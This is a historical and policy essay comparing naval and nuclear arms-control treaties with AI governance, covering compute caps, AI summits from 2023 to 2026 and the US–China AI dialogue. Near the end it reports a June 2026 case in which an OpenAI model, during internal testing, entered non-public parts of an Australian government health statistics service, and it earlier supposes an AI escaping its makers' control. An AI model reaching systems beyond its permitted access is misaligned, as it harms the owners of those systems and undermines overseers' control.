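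The United States deliberately left multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) out of the agreement because it wanted to stay free to pursue them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, recommended the deal because it interrupted Soviet programs and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". The usual excuse is that limits on MIRVs could not be verified, since a satellite can count silos but cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile. Yet a ban on flight tests would have kept an unproven weapon out of service, and Arms Control Wonk (2016) recalls that a government advisory committee told the Nixon administration it could monitor such a ban without inspectors on the ground. The talks also started a year late, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* regards the delay as damaging because the United States proved the technology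 in the meantime.

Moscow also kept some freedom. The agreement barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced and carried up to six warheads.

### Why a limit moves effort

A navy free to choose divides its budget so that the last million spent on battleships adds about as much strength as the last million spent on cruisers. If a treaty caps battleships, the best remaining use for the money, shipyards and designers is whatever comes closest to a battleship. A large cruiser is also worth more than before, because it is now the strongest ship that anyone may build freely. For missiles, the number of warheads is the number of launchers multiplied by the number of warheads on each. If launchers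 are fixed at 1,000, the only way to add warheads is to put more on each missile, and one more per missile adds 1,000.

A treaty therefore achieves less when there is a good substitute for the weapon it limits. A 10,000-ton cruiser could not fight a battleship, so the Washington treaty left fleets weaker than the planned battleships would have made them. A warhead from a MIRV missile could destroy a city about as well as a warhead carried alone, so the launcher freeze did much less to limit destruction. The 1963 test ban had a similar weakness because it let weapons designers keep testing underground.

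British cruiser building began after the Washington treaty, as one would expect if the treaty caused it, but the American MIRV program was already six years old, counting from the Minuteman decision, when SALT I froze launchers. *MIRV A Brief History Minuteman* (1976), a government history, gives two main reasons for the program: getting past missile defenses and hitting a growing list of Soviet targets. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day as the freeze, removed most of the first reason, but deployment continued. The United States could accept the freeze because it already had MIRVs, which it had adopted for other reasons. Governments may prefer to limit what they no longer need, which would produce the same pattern as substitution even if the treaty had not moved the competition.

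The idea that limits moved the competition elsewhere fits the Soviet side somewhat better. The Soviet Union had been adding around 200 land-based missiles a year, and after 1972 it could strengthen its land-based force only by improving the missiles it was allowed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* says that the Soviet Union had far surpassed the United States in MIRVs by the early 1980s. But it would very likely have copied the American MIRVs even without the limits.

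### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union responded differently to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by violating it in secret. The convention banned all biological weapons, which left no legal kind to switch to, and it provided for no inspections. In the next two years the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and greatly enlarged its weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Moscow blamed on tainted meat. Western governments had little idea of the program's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

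The Soviet Union could have legally relied on nuclear and chemical weapons, but cheating on the biological weapons ban was easy. Hall notes that ships were simple to measure, hard to hide and slow to build. A biological plant is none of these, since the same equipment can make vaccines or anthrax. Where rivals could see each other's weapons, they mostly obeyed the limits and competed in ways the treaties allowed, though Japan reportedly built cruisers some 3,000 tons heavier than it declared. A broader ban leaves fewer legal ways to compete, but it also makes cheating more rewarding and so depends more on inspection.

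### What the treaties saved, and compared with what

Defenders of these treaties say they saved money, slowed the growth of arsenals and gave each side a better view of the other. President Herbert Hoover estimated that the London treaty would save the United States up to $1 billion over six years. He measured the saving against a much larger fleet that Britain had proposed at Geneva in 1927 and the American delegates had rejected.

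Two members of the House of Commons disagreed over this choice of baseline in April 1930. According to Hansard (1930), the British Empire then had 327,111 tons of cruisers in service, the United States 90,500 and Japan 166,815. Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour member, compared the new treaty with these existing fleets and pointed out that all three would grow under it, the American one very substantially. The First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, called this "the most unfair construction" because it ignored the ships under construction and the programs that would have continued until 1936.

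In 1921 the British Admiralty wanted eight new capital ships at a cost of £84 million. A 1925 newspaper in the Papers Past archive reported that large cruisers cost £3 million each, so the 13 that the empire had built or was building by 1928 would have cost about £39 million. That looks like a large saving, even after adding the two battleships that the Washington Naval Treaty let Britain build. But the Admiralty's plan was not a forecast of what Britain would have built without the treaty, and some of the saving would have happened anyway. Hall thinks that cuts to the Royal Navy were inevitable in 1921, and that admirals in several countries accepted the treaty because they preferred shrinking together to shrinking alone.

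The American notes of 1972 likewise recommended comparing SALT I with no agreement instead of an ideal one. Another five years of building 200 missiles a year would have given the Soviet Union about 1,000 more launchers, many of which it could later have fitted with several warheads each. Nobody knows whether it would have built them. Critics who cite the growth in warheads against the treaty have to assume there would have been fewer without it, which is hard to believe because both MIRV programs had other causes. The fairer criticism is that the negotiators passed up a ban on MIRV tests that might have worked.

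It is easier to show that the treaties gave each side better information about the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them, and agreed to discuss doubts about compliance in a standing commission. These rules helped each government plan for its rival's actual forces rather than imagined ones.

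### Bargaining chips and wounded pride

Arms talks can encourage countries to build more weapons. Lloyd George appointed Lord Lee to the Admiralty in 1921 to cut spending, but Beatty soon persuaded Lee that Britain needed to start new battleships to have something to trade. That year's budget included £2.5 million toward four of them. In this small case, diplomacy sped up an arms program, as the backfire claim predicts. But Britain also cut its cruiser program in 1927 and 1929, hoping that others would follow.

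The treaties did more lasting harm in Japan. Many naval officers and nationalists resented a battleship allowance three-fifths the size of America's. Hall argues that the ratio isolated the pro-Western politicians who had accepted it, and that the London treaty became the center of a constitutional crisis that helped bring militarists to power. The depression also contributed a great deal to the militarists' rise, and Japan had ambitions in China regardless of the treaties. The same agreements worked well between Britain and the United States because they let Britain give up its naval supremacy gracefully.

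### A cap on training compute

Many proposals for governing AI would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* explains that supporters of these proposals treat advanced chips much as nuclear agreements treat uranium and plutonium, as a physical input that governments can control. Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may use more than a fixed amount of compute, *C*. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of size *C* has an effective compute of *C* × *g*^*t*, meaning it produces a model that would have needed that much compute at the start. With *g* = 3, effective compute is 27 times higher after three years, even if both countries obey the cap.

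A *g* of three is close to the published estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates from the results of models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, *g* is about 2.8 and the three-year increase is about 23-fold. The paper's range of five to 14 months gives a three-year increase of anywhere from sixfold to nearly 150-fold.

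A cap on training compute could slow or speed up algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, so progress at a fixed size might be slower. But a cap would also give companies a strong reason to move their best researchers to efficiency, as export controls on chips already do for Chinese developers. If the cap applied only to individual runs, companies would also have spare chips for experiments.

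Besides using more efficient algorithms, a company could get around a cap on training by giving a finished model more time to reason about each question, or by running thousands of copies together, using the chips it could no longer use for training. It could also buy better data, connect the model to software tools, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). If the cap covered only the first stage of training, the company could do more in the later stages. Running the model for longer is probably the closest equivalent of the 10,000-ton cruiser, because it uses the same equipment as the capped activity.

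The cap could still be worth having. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that compute quadruples every year while algorithms improve at Ho's rate, effective compute grows about 1,400-fold in three years, compared with 23-fold under the cap. This is the same argument as Alexander's, and it also depends on a projection of what the companies would have done without the cap.

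To hold effective compute steady, the two governments would have to lower the cap by about two-thirds every year or limit algorithms too. Limiting algorithms would be very intrusive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognizable. Such standards would make military AI easier to monitor but would not slow the development of more capable models.

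Lowering the cap on a schedule looks more practical, provided the original agreement includes the schedule. The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits from battleships to cruisers. If algorithms kept improving at Ho's rate for eight years, an unchanged cap would allow about 4,000 times as much effective compute.

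## How fear of nuclear war led to restraint, 1962 to 1987

In October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders both thought they might be days away from nuclear war. Within a year, they had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals and ban most kinds of nuclear test. This is a strong example of two rivals showing restraint because they feared the same danger. There was another scare in 1983, but it is harder to show that fear led to the 1987 treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles.

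### What Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote

The crisis began when American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010).

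On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that if war broke out, "it would not be in our power to stop it" (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). He compared the two leaders to men pulling on a knotted rope. The harder both pulled, the tighter the knot would get, until somebody had to cut it. His fear of a process that neither leader could control once it started is much closer to the fear of losing control of AI than the 1939 fear of a German bomb was.

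Khrushchev also explained the security dilemma well. He wrote that a cannon is defensive when it guards a border and offensive when an army masses behind it, and that the same is true of missiles. But he was arguing his own case, since he wanted Kennedy to lift the blockade, and his government had lied about the missiles for weeks. His decision two days later is better evidence that he was afraid. He agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to take American missiles out of Turkey, even though the secrecy of the second promise made him look like the loser.

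Both men had reason to think that they were losing control of events. Unredacted describes near-disasters involving American U-2 spy planes and a Soviet submarine on which the US Navy dropped depth charges. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* prints the messages Khrushchev and Kennedy exchanged on October 28, when the worst of the crisis was over. Khrushchev wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger," they could make real progress, and he put the spread of nuclear weapons and a test ban first. Treaties followed on testing in 1963 and on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

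In securitization terms, both leaders presented the whole world as the thing to be protected, and each was the other's audience. They were already frightened in 1962, whereas the scientists who campaigned for international control in 1946 had to frighten the people in charge.

### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages took hours to deliver, so on October 28, 1962, Khrushchev had his read out on the radio. Kennedy said in his answer, the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), that he was replying before the official text had reached him. To avoid such delays, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, at first a teleprinter link.

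PNND, a network of legislators who favor disarmament, traces the idea and early drafts of the hotline to 1954 and says the Cuban missile crisis finally prompted its adoption. So the scare led the governments to adopt something cheap that had already been proposed and that nobody had much reason to oppose. The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) says the United States used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean, and that the line was used again in the 1973 war. The two governments agreed in 1971, 1984 and 1988 to improve it. The hotline is the obvious precedent for the US–China incident channel of 2026.

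The test ban was harder to negotiate. Talks had begun in 1958 and had resumed before the Cuban missile crisis. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a letter written a month before the crisis peaked, Khrushchev discussed an American suggestion to reach agreement by January 1, 1963. The obstacle was inspection, because instruments abroad could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy relayed his scientists' view that automatic stations would leave some cases in doubt, so somebody would have to visit the site.

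In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he accepted a few inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed this and added that perhaps only people responsible for such weapons fully understood what they could do. The United States had lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three, and thought an American negotiator had hinted that two to four would be enough. The negotiator denied it, and the two leaders could not settle the remaining difference of about half a dozen inspections a year, even though they had just come close to nuclear war.

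In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so leaving out underground tests avoided the need for inspectors.

Khrushchev had rejected almost the same limited test ban when the United States and Britain offered it in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. He accepted it nine months after the crisis. The same leaders were in charge in Washington and Moscow both times, which makes this an unusually good before-and-after comparison.

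Fear of nuclear war was not the only reason for this restraint, though. In those months the Soviet quarrel with China became an open break, which gave Khrushchev new reasons, rooted in ordinary power politics, to want better relations with Washington and to hinder China's bomb program. Fallout mattered too. The heavy testing of 1961 and 1962 had spread radioactive strontium around the world, and parents knew that it was getting into milk and children's teeth. But fallout supports the argument that shared danger leads to restraint, because it harmed the country that ran the test along with everyone else.

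Khrushchev hoped for more than a test ban. In a July 1963 letter, printed as HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he pressed for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the alliances never agreed to one. The American military chiefs supported the test ban on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

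### The treaties of 1968 and 1972

The connection with Cuba is weaker for the later treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and China tested one in 1964. The Soviet Union was particularly anxious to keep the bomb away from West Germany. The two superpowers therefore shared a fear, but mostly of other countries' weapons. The treaty required them only to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament where their own arsenals were concerned, and India complained, reasonably, that this was unequal. During the negotiations, the United States did give up a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, because the Soviet Union would not sign the treaty while that plan was under consideration.

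In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to defend their whole territory against missiles. The reasoning was that both populations may be safer if neither has much of a defense. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 200 to survive a surprise attack. An enemy defense that can stop 150 warheads is nearly useless against the full 1,000, but it would stop most of the 200. The country will then worry that its enemy might strike first and hope to survive the reply, so it builds more missiles and has more reason to fire early in a crisis. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, explained this in 1967 to Alexei Kosygin, Khrushchev's successor as premier. Kosygin was indignant, because defending one's people seemed to him plainly moral, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

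In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler attributes much of the change to an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose knowledge governments accept as authoritative. Members of such a community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In this case they were mostly American physicists and economists who worked at universities, at the RAND Corporation (a research institute that advised the air force) and on the president's science committee. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations of one came largely from these experts' theories and models. In Adler's account, the experts developed the idea of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the ABM Treaty.

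Some of the experts had changed their minds. Adler quotes Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, who directed the staff of a 1957 study of how to protect the United States from attack. The work convinced Wiesner that protecting the population was not really feasible. The experts were also a coalition of factions, and some scientists who wanted disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure.

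In September 1962, scientists from both blocs met in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on nuclear dangers, and discussed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes". Khrushchev took this for a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In a letter that December, Kennedy replied that he had heard it was a Soviet proposal, that the American scientists involved had spoken only for themselves, and that none of them was a seismologist. The idea had gone from a private meeting to both heads of government within three months, which supports Adler, but neither leader was clear whose idea it was.

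Adler explains where the idea of limiting missile defenses came from better than he explains why Moscow accepted it when it did. The Soviet Union had a crude defensive system around its capital, while the United States was richer and had better radars and computers. If Soviet leaders expected to lose a race in missile defense, they had reason to want a limit with or without a theory to justify it. Washington also had doubts about the expense, and the Senate had approved the American system in 1969 only on a tie-breaking vote. The experts probably contributed an arrangement that both governments could regard as fair.

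### Locks against unauthorized launch

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would copy the idea, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. They shared the concept but withheld the technical details, which might have helped an enemy defeat the locks.

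*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a precedent for sharing solutions to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns. Sharing might also signal that a government does not want a race.

The motive for sharing nuclear safety technology applies well to AI, but the technology itself is less comparable. A lock makes a warhead safer without making its explosion bigger, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army. Governments might find it easier to share tests for dangerous behavior, provided a rival couldn't also use the tests to build a better model.

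### The war scare of 1983 and the INF Treaty

Fear of nuclear war doesn't last by itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will always work. By the early 1980s the superpowers were on bad terms again, and both were deploying new missiles in Europe.

In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." About 100 million Americans saw it in November. That month NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote that Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them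 nobody intended to attack them. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech. In his memoirs he recalled his surprise at learning that many senior Soviet officials were truly afraid of America.

This is decent evidence that Reagan changed his mind about what the Soviets wanted, but it doesn't show that the film or the exercise made him want to get rid of nuclear weapons. In 1981 he had already proposed abolishing the intermediate-range missiles that the 1987 treaty banned. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. After seeing the film, he wrote that America had to keep a deterrent, so the film hadn't changed his policy in any simple way.

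The extent of Soviet leaders' fear is still disputed. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack during the exercise. The dispute matters less for explaining Reagan's actions, because he acted on what he believed about their fears.

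Nuclear winter is a closer parallel to the danger from AI. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause severe cold far from the targets. If they were right, a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering a single hit might still starve. Reagan brought up nuclear winter in an interview in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March, said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of it had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was recalling a decision he was proud of, and there is little sign that the research changed either side's plans for war. Sears counted nuclear winter as at least a partial success in getting states to act on a threat to humanity, and "partial" seems right.

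Reagan's fear of nuclear war also led him to start a weapons program. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research effort on shooting down missiles that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Soviet leaders suspected that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and survive the retaliation, as the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty would predict. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in 1986, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over the initiative. This is the strongest support for the backfire claim in these years, because Reagan took a danger to humanity seriously and responded with a technology that his rival found threatening.

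The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases and monitored missile factories from outside.

But after the scare, the talks first broke down. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, three days after the film was broadcast, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Agreement came only under Gorbachev, who had economic reasons for wanting it and told colleagues in 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race. He also described the American Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in minutes, as a pistol held to his country's head. Advocates of military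 strength can therefore point out that NATO got the treaty by deploying missiles first. Dread of nuclear war probably made Gorbachev readier to accept foreign inspectors and unequal cuts, and the 1986 disaster at the Chernobyl nuclear power station seems to have deepened that dread. But his fear is very hard to separate from his need to save money.

### Other explanations, and the weapons that kept coming

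Some historians would explain all these agreements by parity, arguing that once neither side could win a nuclear war, both had an interest in limits. Parity explains the 1972 agreements fairly well, but not those of 1963, when the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 4,200. Cost helps to explain the ABM and INF treaties but not the hotline or the test ban, which saved little money. A change of leader probably best explains the timing of the INF Treaty, but it can't explain why Khrushchev changed his position on a limited test ban. So the case that fear produced restraint rests mainly on the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

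The agreements made an accidental war less likely and cut fallout sharply, but they did not stop the arms race. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons grew from nearly 30,000 in 1962 to more than 60,000 in 1986, and under SALT I the superpowers went on adding warheads. The Soviet Union's humiliation at backing down in Cuba may have sped up the race. Soon after the crisis, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The Soviet Union then built missiles very quickly, though several types were already in development.

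### When fear leads to restraint

In the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared a war that nobody could stop, and each knew that the other did too. This shared fear gave them a reason to talk, but one can't count on it arising. Stalin had shown no such fear in 1946. In 1983 there was plenty of fear, but officials on each side mostly feared an attack by the other, which gives a government a reason to arm. Reagan was also slow to realize that anyone could be afraid of him.

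In 1962, people could also see the danger without relying on a model, because ships, aircraft and submarines were confronting one another. But a near-disaster isn't enough by itself to produce restraint. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a city street, and within days the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Restraint doesn't always require a recent near-disaster either, since the treaties of 1968 and 1972 came years after the Cuban missile crisis.

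Both sides' ability to check compliance was more consistently important. The hotline needed no checking. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that foreign instruments could detect. The INF Treaty abolished an entire class of missile, which made checking simpler because a single missile left after the destruction was complete would be a violation.

A scare over AI could do less to encourage restraint than the Cuban missile crisis did. By 1962, seventeen years after Hiroshima, Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew how powerful nuclear weapons were, so the crisis raised their estimate of the danger without making the weapons look more valuable. If an AI system escaped its makers' control and caused serious damage, it would frighten governments, but it would also demonstrate abilities that some of them might want.

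## Extinction warnings, AI summits and the US–China dialogue, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the effort to present AI as a threat to all of humanity reached heads of government. Over the next three years, governments held four large summits on AI, and the American and Chinese presidents took up the subject. This attempt at macrosecuritization is recent enough that one can date most of the steps and compare them with what governments were spending and building.

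### The warnings and their audiences

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory stopped.

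The best-known warning came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its main claim was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). It put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some Chinese academics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

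The statement was easy to sign because it contained no specific request and wasn't addressed to anyone in particular. Each government could decide for itself whether making AI a priority meant regulating it, funding safety research or building more of it. Some of the people describing the danger were raising billions of dollars to build the technology, so an official could easily have concluded that it was worth having.

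In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was harder to misread. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it, so a government that responded by racing would plainly be doing the opposite of what the signatories wanted. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and several prominent Chinese scientists. The heads of the leading American laboratories did not sign.

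### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of the same three companies in May 2023. On June 7, eight days after the extinction statement, his government announced it would host an AI safety summit. Sunak also hoped Britain would become the home of AI safety regulation, so national ambition was part of the effort from the start.

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was the closest AI had come to the great-power consensus that Sears thought macrosecuritization needs. But the consensus was limited. Sunak had to defend inviting China against members of his own party, and on the second day a smaller group without China agreed with companies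 that governments would test new models before release. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the summit, argued that AI also poses an existential threat to individuals, such as a pensioner who loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

The organizers of the Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made the summit's most specific promises. They agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

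France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

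India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, which dealt mainly with economic growth and wider access to AI. Indian ministers also promoted more than $200 billion of investment pledges. The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley declaration too, but the New Delhi text contained much less about catastrophe.

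Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had set it up in 2023 to test advanced models. Ministers said the renamed institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

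Wæver would probably have expected the British change, because almost every threat on the ministers' list involves a human enemy and loss of control does not. But the institute's work changed less than its name. It kept studying loss of control and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so the new name is weak evidence that the government stopped caring about that danger.

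The summits changed subject for several reasons that had little to do with how officials understood the extinction warnings. Donald Trump, who opposed most AI regulation, replaced Joe Biden as president three weeks before the Paris summit. Each host country also had industries to promote.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

The United States and China had already tried talking about AI. In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks on AI did not continue.

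Trump and Xi revived the US–China AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing to a new round of talks on AI safety but announcing few details, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The American side wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept chip export controls out of these talks.

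Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange in November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean that the governments were discussing only systems far more capable than people. The Chinese text did not use the term, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports.

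Neither text defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions a case that shows why a definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and testing exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion by an American company and have to decide whether it was an accident or espionage. A quick warning from Washington would help only if they believed it, and they might not, because a government caught spying could also blame a runaway model.

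The November round was supposed to settle such details. A Chinese negotiator said there had been too little time for them in September, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary suggested that the two sides define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents each must report and how quickly, and agree on what happens to a side that fails to report. The plans Bessent described in a speech on November 10 only partly overlapped with these suggestions. He also wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

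It is unclear whether the round took place as a separate meeting. As of November 17, neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the US government may count that meeting as the promised exchange. But on November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what should come next?") still described the next session as scheduled for November.

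The Shenzhen meeting produced two loosely worded understandings. Trump said he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. A commander who approves, within seconds, every target a machine suggests is involved in some sense, and a foreign government cannot see how carefully the commander checks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

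### Did the summits and warnings make governments race?

Officials might race because they hear how powerful AI is, or because they see other leaders attending a summit and worry about being left out. If either happened, there should be new spending, weapons programs or export restrictions that officials justified by citing the warnings or the summit.

Several important steps in the US–China AI race came too early to be responses to the extinction statement or the AI summits. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. China's Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement and six months before the Bletchley summit. The Politburo's call came after the open letter asking for a pause, but Chinese companies had been hurrying to match ChatGPT since the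 winter, and the Politburo also told officials to guard against AI's risks.

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the British government did commit new money, tripling its funding for a public network of AI supercomputers from £100 million to £300 million. But it had announced the network that March, before the extinction statement, and the network was partly meant to support safety research. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including further money for the network. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would hardly have shelved them, although this one later revived some of the spending.

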